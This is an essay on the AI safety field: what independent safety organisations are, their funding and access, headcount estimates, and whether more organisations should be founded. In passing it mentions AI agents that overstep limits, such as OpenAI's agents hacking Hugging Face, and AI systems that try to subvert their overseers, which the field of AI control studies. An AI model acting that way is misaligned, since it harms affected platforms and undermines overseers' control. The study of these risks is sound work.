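# The case for more independent AI safety organisations, and how the supply of researchers and organisations grows

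## What an independent AI safety organisation is, and where the existing ones came from

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People could cause that harm deliberately, for example if a criminal or a state used an AI model to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It could also happen by accident if a system were misaligned, which Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes as pursuing goals no one gave it and harming people along the way.

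AI safety work falls into roughly three kinds. Technical researchers look for ways to train AI systems to do what people want, to understand what goes on inside them, and to keep control of them if the training has failed. Evaluators measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. People in policy and governance work on the laws, standards and company rules that determine who may build or release what. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, uses a narrower term, "AI existential safety", for work on risks comparable in moral weight to human extinction. The oldest organisations started out of concern about those risks.

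An independent AI safety organisation works mainly on reducing serious risks from AI and is not owned or run by a frontier developer. Frontier developers, also called labs, are the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people think there are too few independent safety organisations. Hobbhahn (2023) argued this at length in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, shortly after starting one himself, Apollo Research, and warned readers of the bias this created.

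### Five kinds of employer

Someone who wants to work on AI safety for a living can join an AI developer's safety team, an independent nonprofit, a for-profit safety company, a government institute or a university group.

Anthropic's safety researchers are an example of a developer's team. They can use the company's computing power to study unreleased models, and they answer to the company's management.

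METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent nonprofit funded almost entirely by donations. It studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them.

Goodfire, founded in 2024, is a for-profit start-up that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Hobbhahn says that such companies may find it easier to raise money because venture capitalists far outnumber donors, but that investors will eventually want a product, and that founders who hide their real aims from them are heading for a conflict.

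The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government institute whose civil servants test frontier models. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group at the University of California, Berkeley, professors and doctoral students do the research and publish it as other academics do.

Everything in this list except the developer's team counts as independent under the definition above. People who call for new organisations mostly mean nonprofits and companies, since a philanthropist can start those but not a government institute. The different kinds also have financial ties to each other. UK AISI is one of METR's donors, for instance, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which applies the European Union's AI law.

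### Four kinds of independence

Not being owned by an AI developer is a weak test of independence, because an organisation can pass it and still depend on developers for money, access to their models, its staff's next jobs, or permission to publish.

An organisation is financially independent if its income does not come from the companies it studies. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from people who work at frontier ones. It does use large amounts of free model time from developers, which it discloses. In contrast, The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI, the AI auditing institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, had taken donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presents these donors as insiders who want more accountability.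 Both positions are defensible, though METR's is easier to check from outside. Neither addresses dependence on a single philanthropist. Epoch AI's *Funders*, the donor list of a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, shows one grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.

Independence of access means that an evaluator can examine a model without relying on the developer's goodwill. Almost no evaluators have it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed practice up to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. The few with deeper access had negotiated it through individual confidential contracts. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026 because the four companies allowed it. European rules offer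 some support for independent access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with its AI law, tells developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

Independence of staff and careers means that the people who judge a company do not own part of it and are not hoping to work there next. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who holds shares in a company from leading its audit, such as a researcher who left OpenAI with shares and now audits it. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. They acknowledge that a strict ban on shareholders could leave too few qualified auditors, because so many experts hold shares in frontier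 companies and former employees of private companies often cannot sell theirs at short notice. As a compromise, they would let people who recently left a company work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task.

Independence of publication is the freedom to publish findings that the developer dislikes. For its 2026 report on the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside an AI company, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. This gave METR substantial but incomplete independence, because a company could withhold evidence that would have persuaded a sceptical reader. Some withholding is sensible. The Canadian government's institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, argues that evaluators should be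 open about an evaluation's purpose and method but keep secret any details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

An organisation can be strong on one count and weak on another, and METR is a fair example: strict about money, dependent for access.

### From a few institutes to a field, 2000 to 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the first of these organisations, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to create safe advanced AI. According to Burden et al., the institute turned to the dangers of AI only later. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it lasted until 2024 (Sandberg, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, 2024). *Timeline of AI safety* names two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn,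 as key funders in these early years. Tallinn also founded the Future of Life Institute with four others in March 2014, according to *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. Most of the early research was theoretical. Researchers treated a future AI as an ideal rational agent and asked what would go wrong if someone gave it a badly chosen goal.

Two things changed that. From 2012 neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of examples, began to beat older methods at one task after another, so researchers had real systems to experiment on. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden et al. credit the combination with attracting talent and funding. From 2016 the field had university centres, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in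 Cambridge, and safety researchers inside companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. AI policy centres followed, with the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018 and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019.

Many AI safety nonprofits were founded between 2021 and 2023. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center started in 2021, the Center for AI Safety, FAR and Epoch AI in 2022, and METR and Apollo Research in 2023. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists technical safety groups of every kind with their founding years. Five were founded before 2016, nine in 2021, fourteen in 2022 and ten in 2023. McAleese compiled the list from web searches in 2025, so groups that started early and folded quickly are probably missing, and the real rise may have been less steep.

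FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become large donors to AI safety, went bankrupt in November 2022. Ten months later, Hobbhahn guessed that the likely reasons the field was short of funds included the crash, a general economic downturn, and caution among funders whose earlier bets had disappointed them. By McAleese's dates, the founding of new groups slowed a little in 2023 but did not stop, though these dates don't show how many people the new groups could afford to hire.

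Governments were the last to set up AI safety organisations. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in late 2023, which have since become the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed a year later and was recently renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members.

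### The comparison with aviation, medicine and finance

Nobody planned the existing organisations as a set, and funders have begun to ask what a complete set would look like. *Project Tailwind*, a September 2026 call for founders from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), bases its answer on other industries. It argues that any industry whose failures can do serious harm needs a "safety ecosystem", and that until recently AI had nothing like one. Aviation has authorities that certify aircraft and investigators who examine crashes. Medicine has regulators of drug trials and systems that watch for outbreaks of disease. In finance, independent auditors check companies' accounts, and deposit insurance repays savers when a bank fails.

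The comparison helps because it splits "safety" into separate jobs. One body checks the product before people rely on it, another finds out why it failed, and a third limits the damage. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why outsiders have to do some of this work. It argues that in clinical trials and aviation, compulsory disclosure, independent audit and incident reporting keep information reliable where private incentives would not. A few AI safety groups already do such jobs on a small scale. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the chief scientist of Redwood Research helped to investigate (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

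A nonprofit evaluator lacks the powers of a crash investigator, who can demand the flight recorder, or an aviation authority, which can ground an aircraft. Brundage and colleagues describe an AI sector in which developers take part voluntarily, only a few do, and standards are still immature. Accountants and aircraft inspectors have had standards for independence and qualifications for decades, but as late as June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what those standards should be for outside evaluators of high-risk models.

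Legal powers don't guarantee independence either. Brundage and colleagues blame the 737 MAX disasters on a regime that let Boeing certify too much of its own work, and they trace the failures at Enron and Wirecard to auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Outside bodies in other industries also once lacked legal powers. American law made pre-market approval of drugs compulsory only after a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Aviation's leaders championed the 1926 law that made some certification compulsory, because they believed aeroplanes would fall short of their commercial potential unless the federal government acted on safety. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body, built a business on certificates that no manufacturer had to buy, because customers avoided products without one. So outside bodies can do useful work before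 the law backs them if customers, insurers or governments care about the result, though it is less clear that AI's customers do.

The comparison also doesn't settle who should found the missing bodies. Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in safety tests that need deep access to a model. They would leave tests from the outside, and audits of a company's governance and security, to private evaluators under public oversight. If they are right, aviation and medicine are a good reason to want outside scrutiny of AI but only a partial reason to want more charities and start-ups.

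### Two separate claims

The case for more independent organisations combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that more people should work on AI safety, and the second is that more of them should do so in new organisations outside the developers.

Someone could think AI safety needs more people but want Anthropic or an established nonprofit to hire them all. Hobbhahn grants that in normal circumstances it is wiser to join an existing organisation than to start one. Someone could also want more organisations without wanting more people in the field. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of frontier companies could have more impact by starting their own projects, and if those employees already work on safety, their move to a new organisation doesn't increase the number of people working on it.

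Hobbhahn links the two claims with the empirical premise that existing organisations cannot grow fast enough to take in the good people who apply. If that premise is false, or has stopped being true since 2023, the case for new organisations has to rest on the value of independence.

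## How many people work on AI safety, and what "too few" means

The most detailed public count of people working on AI safety is in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. In September 2025 he estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two people who each spend half their week on safety as one. Roughly 600 were in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

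### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, also shared data with him. For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page on its website, LinkedIn and its publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs. For the large AI companies, he relied partly on research agendas and papers, and he included only teams that worked full time on safety or interpretability.

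His technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs, plus three that had closed. The totals in his text and tables differ, but the differences are small compared with the guesswork in the individual entries. The rows of the technical table add up to 629 FTEs with the closed groups included, as the text says, but the table's last line gives 645, probably because an earlier version listed Apart Research twice. For non-technical work, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table gives 45 and 489.

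More than half of the active technical groups have five or fewer FTEs. The largest are UK AISI with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31. Some of the 604 FTEs don't do research, since the list includes MATS (20 FTEs) and other organisations that mainly train or host researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta together account for only 90 FTEs. If that is right, about 85% of technical safety staff already work outside the big AI developers.

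In 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. By these estimates, technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025 and non-technical staff grew fivefold. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, also estimated a total of 400. The charity's previous estimate was 300.

He also fitted curves to the data from 2010 to 2025, which give annual growth of 24% in the number of technical organisations and 21% in technical FTEs. For non-technical work, he reports growth of about 30% a year in both organisations and FTEs, but this is harder to interpret because he fitted a straight line, which has no constant percentage growth rate. As a cross-check, he searched Google Scholar for researchers who list AI governance as an interest and found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025.

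Some of this growth comes from a more thorough search for organisations. McAleese's 2022 model forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025, a fifth below the 604 he later counted. But the new list includes organisations he left out in 2022, so the gap is poor evidence that the field grew faster than he expected.

### What the critics found

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts people who work at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. An academic can study safety full time without belonging to an AI safety organisation. McAleese, who wrote the analysis, agreed. He gave the example of someone who splits the week between running ordinary benchmarks and devising new alignment methods, and who is not on his list.

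The same critic pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. McAleese listed 10 technical FTEs at CHAI, but a member of CHAI would have said 18. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's figure of 30.

He also counted some people he should have left out. He listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as having 25 non-technical FTEs. One of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very powerful AI, and the rest on a broad range of ethics and humanities topics. The commenter expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

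One reader tried to estimate the net error in McAleese's count from his revisions. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but by 2025 his figure for 2016 had risen above 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering groups years after they started, the true number today is probably 50% to 100% higher than his count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

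McAleese changed his method between his 2022 and 2025 posts. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he used each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding, which raises the early figures even if he found no new groups.

The 2025 method also makes growth look slower than it was. For example, the model has 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. For 2015, the model has about 50 people in total, but a reader remembered at most 30 doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese conceded that his figure was too high. Growth from 30 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 would be 35% a year instead of 21%. The reader was probably counting a narrower kind of research than McAleese's list covers, so the true rate is probably above 21% but may be below 35%.

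### Figures from 2026

Later estimates are either rougher or narrower. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gives 80,000 Hours' current estimate as "only a few thousand people" working on a broad set of dangers, one of which is a small group using AI to seize power. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is fairly confident from knowing the organisations that the number working on misalignment alone is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He also mentions newer estimates that the charity commissioned from a forecaster, which were unpublished when he wrote.

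One new count is based on actual staff, but it covers only AI companies. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson from March 2026, gives an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to give Olson figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm defined safety staff broadly, including people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones.

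Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's figure. The wider definition and six months of hiring explain some of the difference, but McAleese had also said he might be underestimating the number of safety staff at companies. Replacing his figures with Glass.ai's total of 373 for the same companies gives a field of about 1,400 people, roughly a quarter of whom work for frontier developers. The true total could plausibly be two or three thousand once the missing academics and Chinese groups are included.

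Whether that is too few depends on the comparison. The field might be too small for the difficulty of the problem, too small compared with the effort to make AI more capable, or too small to employ all the able people who want to join.

### Too few for the size of the problem

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn estimated how much the field would need to grow, in a passage he labelled "fairly speculative". He put the field at 100 to 500 people in 2023. If solving alignment is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000, the field would have to grow about a thousandfold.

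How fast the field needs to grow depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had given a median estimate of about 2040, which would require tenfold growth every five years. Hobbhahn preferred to plan for 2033 or earlier. He also wanted the first hundredfold increase within three to five years, so that researchers could build up expertise and start on projects that take a long time to produce results. He therefore asked for tenfold growth every two years, or a factor of about 3.2 each year.

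| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (fitted curve for technical staff) | 3.6 years | 12 years | 36 years |
| 35% (if the field had 30 people in 2015) | 2.3 years | 8 years | 23 years |
| 58% (tenfold every five years) | 1.5 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| 216% (tenfold every two years) | 7 months | 2 years | 6 years |

The field has grown far more slowly than Hobbhahn asked for. Tenfold growth from September 2023 would have produced between 1,000 and 5,000 people by September 2025, when McAleese counted 604 technical FTEs. At 21% growth a year, technical safety research would reach the size of the Manhattan Project around 2053 and of Apollo around 2059. Growth may well speed up now that the field's largest funder has multiplied its commitments, but even 35% a year would be far below Hobbhahn's rate.

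The comparison is doubtful, though. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and most of Apollo's worked for contractors who manufactured rockets, spacecraft and their parts. Their managers knew what they were trying to make and could divide it into pieces with specifications. Alignment researchers still disagree about which methods will work and how to tell whether they have succeeded, so nobody could write useful job descriptions for a hundred thousand of them.

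In replies to comments under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese suggested projects that involve more research. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers in some 20 centres. About 3,000 work on site at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the ITER fusion experiment has about 2,000 engineers and scientists. About 2,000 researchers worked on Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, not counting the people who manufactured and distributed it. These figures are rough because he got them from ChatGPT with web search. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

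Compared with a benchmark of 3,000 researchers, the technical safety field in 2025 was too small by a factor of five. At 21% growth a year, it would reach that size around 2034. The Manhattan and Apollo comparisons imply a factor of 200 to 700, so the choice of comparison affects the estimated shortfall far more than any error in the count. McAleese's projects are only a partial improvement on Hobbhahn's as comparisons, because they also had clearer goals than alignment has.

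Very small teams sometimes succeed too. Mint gives the example of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won the company's chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. A core team of about a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of the work. But this example was chosen in hindsight, and it doesn't help a funder choose which small team to back.

Some people go further and argue that headcount hardly matters, because a handful of exceptional researchers will produce most of the progress and those people already have jobs. Hobbhahn replies that nobody can predict who the exceptional people will be, so it makes sense to bet on many people. He adds that exceptional people get more done with a team around them. He also argues that if ability is so unequally distributed, it will be just as unequal in a field of 10,000 as in one of 500, so the argument gives no reason to stop at the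 present size.

That last reply holds if newcomers are as likely to be exceptional as the people already in the field. A field of 10,000 would then have twenty times as many exceptional researchers as a field of 500. If organisations have already picked out most of the best candidates, the multiple would be smaller. Hobbhahn thinks their selection is nowhere near that good.

People also disagree about timing. Hobbhahn sometimes heard that current research is almost irrelevant and that donors should save their money for the final stretch before transformative AI. He answered that current systems already give useful feedback, for example in interpretability and evaluations, and that even a donor who wanted to spend half the budget in the last year would need trained people to spend it on. These are good reasons for some early growth, but not for tenfold growth every two years.

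### Too few compared with the work on capabilities

The gap between safety and capabilities work is easier to measure. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at companies with more than 11,000 employees in total, so about one employee in thirty works on safety. Glass.ai probably missed some, and Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams. But even if Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the share would be about one in fifteen.

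The ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers must be higher than this, because the other 10,600 employees include salespeople, lawyers and administrators, but outsiders can't work it out while the companies keep their staffing figures private. Adding the thousand or so people whom McAleese counted elsewhere wouldn't help much, because the other side of the comparison would then have to include Chinese developers and most academic research on machine learning.

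Growth rates may matter more than the current ratio of safety workers to capabilities workers. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of people working on capabilities was rising by 30% to 40% a year. If safety grows at 21% a year and capabilities at 35%, the ratio halves in a little over six years. If the 21% is an underestimate and safety has also grown at 35%, the ratio has stayed the same.

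Effort can also be measured in computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team, Superalignment, but Mint reports that the company dissolved the team within a year. Headcount may also become a less informative measure of both safety and capabilities work. Qureshi expects AI systems to take over much of AI research, and a company could then speed up its capabilities work without hiring anyone.

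The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers shows where the companies put their staff. Even an exact ratio wouldn't show how many safety researchers are enough, because a large team might find nothing while a small one finds a method that every developer could use. The ratio supports the case for more safety work most strongly if progress in capabilities sets the deadline for that work, because each new capabilities researcher then leaves safety researchers less time.

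### Too few jobs for the people who want them

Hobbhahn's main argument for new organisations is that existing ones can't take in all the good people who apply. In 2023 he guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many of these people as places. His argument doesn't depend on the Manhattan Project or on the size of the AI companies.

Whether able people are waiting for jobs in AI safety doesn't depend on whether the problem needs a few thousand researchers or a hundred thousand. It matters to anyone thinking of starting an organisation, because a new employer adds researchers to the field only if such people are available. McAleese's and Glass.ai's counts can't show whether they are, because they cover only people who already have a place.

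## The argument from unused talent

Hobbhahn's own organisation, Apollo Research, was in the middle of a hiring round when he published *There should be more AI safety orgs* in September 2023, and he thought the applicants could have staffed a handful of new organisations. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. More people could do useful AI safety work than existing organisations hire. The gap is a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the bar.
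2. Existing organisations cannot grow fast enough to take these people in.
3. Most of the people they reject don't contribute in some other way, so little is lost if a new organisation fails.
4. Delay is costly, because the field needs time to build up expertise before AI becomes far more powerful.
5. Therefore the field needs more organisations.

The range in the first premise comes from two standards. Hobbhahn thought that about twice as many people as there were places could contribute within a month of starting, and that about twenty times as many could do so within half a year if they had a decent mentor.

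He called this a best guess with no solid method behind it. He based it on people he had seen, including good candidates in Apollo's own round, people whom MATS and Redwood Research's two training courses had turned down, MATS graduates who struggled to find full-time work, and machine-learning engineers who wanted to change fields. He kept the underlying numbers private. As a recent founder, he also had an interest in the conclusion.

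Impressions like these tend to exaggerate a surplus, because a dozen employers can reject the same person and each count them as wasted talent. A machine-learning engineer who had led a team commented that many safety organisations had rejected them over the previous year and a half. Another reader asked why advertised salaries were so high if the pool was so large. Employers may have been competing for the few people who needed no training and turning away the many who did.

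The third premise is more convincing for employees than for founders. Hobbhahn expected little loss even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because their staff would have learned something and could apply elsewhere. He thought independent research on a grant was not a realistic alternative for most people, because almost nobody with a family or an established career would take that risk. But a founder who could have had a good job in the field gives up a year or two of useful work if the organisation fails. In a comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Open Philanthropy's officer for technical safety grants said that new organisations often bring complications that other grants don't, especially if the founders are young. She therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start one than for funding the same person's training.

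### Why existing organisations don't simply hire more

The second premise matters because an established organisation already has managers, a payroll and experienced colleagues. If it could take everyone, it would usually be the better place for them. One of Hobbhahn's readers believed this until they talked to people at several safety organisations and learned three reasons why these organisations don't simply hire more people. Large organisations are harder to manage, and their administrative work per person doesn't shrink as much as one might expect. They take longer to change direction because more people have to coordinate. Their projects share a reputation, so one team's blunder can hurt the others.

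Supervision is a further limit. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews that John Teichman held in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. They told him that each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Some larger organisations had room for more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring. A new organisation avoids those rules but doesn't solve the shortage of supervisors, because it has to find its own.

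Redwood Research tried to grow quickly and then had to shrink. At its peak it had 15 researchers, or 20 with interns, but after several rounds of layoffs and other departures it had about 10 by 2023. Hobbhahn thought this might have made funders more cautious about new organisations, though he considered Redwood mostly a success because it had trained very good researchers and developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a neural network computes. Redwood is now expanding again, with more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years.

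Redwood's first expansion supports the second premise, since Redwood had ambitious plans and plenty of applicants but still couldn't keep growing. Its second expansion suggests that the limit isn't permanent. Redwood now has a track record in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers, so new staff have an established line of work to join. It isn't yet clear whether Redwood can absorb the money better this time.

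Other established organisations are growing quickly too. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups, has doubled in six months and plans to double again in the next six. At this pace, an organisation would grow tenfold in 20 months, slightly faster than Hobbhahn wanted the whole field to grow. But Kairos had only three employees until spring 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring. A team that small can double much more easily than a team of 30.

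The second premise was plausible in 2023, when money was short and Redwood was shrinking. It is weaker now that several organisations have the money to expand and are doing so, although most of this growth is still planned.

### Would a founder do more good as a manager?

Most people who can found an organisation could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and one reader told Hobbhahn that they would probably do more good there. Hobbhahn agreed that this was true for many of them, probably most. He thought it depended on how much managing they would get to do, how different their research plans were from the organisation's, and how fast the field had to grow. At the rate existing organisations were hiring in 2023, he expected a founder to build a team faster than a manager could.

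The reader doubted this last point because large and small companies tend to grow by similar percentages, so large ones add more people. An organisation of 40 that grows by a quarter adds ten people. A start-up of three would have to more than quadruple to do the same. Hobbhahn would need to explain why AI safety is different, and Redwood's trouble with growth is only one case.

His point about research plans is stronger. A manager at an evaluations organisation can't easily build a team to work on something its leaders consider unimportant, however fast the organisation is growing. Someone with an unusual plan may therefore have to start a new organisation. The same is true of someone who lives in a country without a safety organisation and can't move. Joining an existing organisation looks better for a capable person who wants to do roughly what Redwood or METR already does.

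Founding new organisations and expanding old ones also compete for the same people. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, both require leaders and experienced operations staff, who handle matters such as finance, contracts and recruitment. The review suggests that leaders may be scarce because technical researchers in AI safety often match chief executives in status and pay, with less risk, while in most other fields chief executives have more of both than specialists. It bases this on reasoning and anecdote, without survey evidence.

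### The shortage of good research agendas

Some critics told Hobbhahn that the field lacked good research agendas, meaning connected sets of questions and methods that can keep a team busy for a year or more. On this view, more organisations would form on their own if there were more agendas and more people able to lead them.

Hobbhahn called this technically true but asked where agendas are supposed to come from. The people who learn to lead research at a large AI company usually stay there. He knew many people without leadership experience who he thought could run an agenda for three to ten staff, and he expected them to make mistakes and improve. A new group could spend its first year replicating other people's work, extending an existing agenda or taking on projects that other organisations wanted to hand over, and develop its own ideas later.

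The objection to this plan is that another group working on a popular agenda does little to answer questions that nobody is studying. Replication has some value, because other researchers build on published results that may be wrong. But a funder who wants to cover neglected problems would get more from one person with a new agenda than from five who extend an old one. Teichman found in his interviews that employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on established agendas, but he thought that training people to set new ones might be worth more to the field. In its 2026 call for founders, Coefficient Giving likewise says there are critical, unsolved safety problems "that no one owns".

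Junior researchers can sometimes build an organisation around a new agenda, as the example of Timaeus shows. In his post, Hobbhahn named two fairly junior researchers whose ideas he would have funded with at least $500,000 for a year. One was Jesse Hoogland, who was applying singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to how neural networks learn. Hoogland's group, Timaeus, had just started with $143,000 from donors on the funding platform Manifund. It grew and later merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation for which Coefficient Giving has approved its largest AI safety grant.

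Manifund tells this story to raise money and naturally chose a success. The example also supports only half of Hobbhahn's reply. Timaeus's founders were junior, but they already had an unusual agenda, so their success is weak evidence about groups that start without one.

### The shortage of mentors

Other critics said there weren't enough mentors for newcomers. Hobbhahn agreed, but answered that all senior people were once junior, that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, and that many capable mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers. New organisations would give more people a chance to learn how to mentor.

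How much this helps depends on how quickly juniors become mentors and how many of them stay. Suppose each senior researcher supervises three juniors, and a junior needs four years to become a supervisor. If all three succeed, the number of seniors quadruples in four years, or grows 41% a year. If only one does, the number doubles, or grows 19% a year, which is close to McAleese's estimate of how fast the technical field has grown. To grow tenfold every two years, as Hobbhahn wanted, each senior would have to turn nine juniors into seniors in two years. These assumptions about supervision are invented, but they show why more employers alone wouldn't produce growth that fast.

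New organisations could still help a little by giving people responsibility earlier. The field could also recruit some supervisors from outside. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, says that a research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. Project managers and executive coaches can do the job well if they know something about the field. They can keep a junior researcher's project on track, though someone else may have to judge whether it was worth starting.

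Hobbhahn was more optimistic about operations staff. He had worried about finding them before he founded Apollo, but by September 2023 he thought there were plenty of good candidates. By 2026 this no longer held for senior posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists operations among the hardest areas to hire for, particularly at the level of chief of staff or head of operations. One such vacancy can stop an organisation from hiring several researchers, because nobody is there to run recruitment or manage the larger team.

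### If a few people produce most of the value

Hobbhahn argued that even if a few exceptional people do most of the useful work, nobody can tell in advance who they will be. Evidence on selection supports him. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships (paid training periods under a mentor) accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers can spend very little time on each one. Even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

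Suppose that a programme like this accepts the top 3% of applicants by score, that scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, and that both follow a normal distribution. A rough calculation suggests it would admit only about a quarter of the applicants who would have been in the best 1%. Some of the others will get in somewhere else, since people apply to several programmes, but a field that selects this strictly probably loses some of its best candidates.

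This is a good reason to give more people a trial, but a weaker one for founding organisations that employ them for years, because a short paid project would show much of what an employer needs to know. If value is so concentrated, it also matters a great deal whether the exceptional people get good colleagues and enough computing power, and an established organisation may be better at providing both.

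### Applicants and vacancies in 2026

There is still a surplus of applicants at junior level. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's estimate of the number of people working in the field in September 2025. Some people will complete more than one fellowship, and others will return to their studies, but existing organisations can't hire them all.

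Hobbhahn wanted at least half of MATS participants to find jobs immediately after the programme, but in 2023 the field was "not even close" to that. MATS now says that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. This isn't quite the same measure, since it gives participants more time to find work. MATS is also more prestigious than most programmes. Still, its graduates seem to have found work in the field more often than Hobbhahn's impressions suggested.

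However, 80,000 Hours says the field lacks senior people, including research managers, founders, and executives who have run teams of 30 or more. Teichman found that organisations short of supervisors would hire only people who needed almost no supervision. They relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted, because a bad hire would use up time they couldn't spare. Established organisations also have openings. Apollo Research itself was advertising several engineering posts with deadlines in January 2026, though an advertisement doesn't show that a post is hard to fill.

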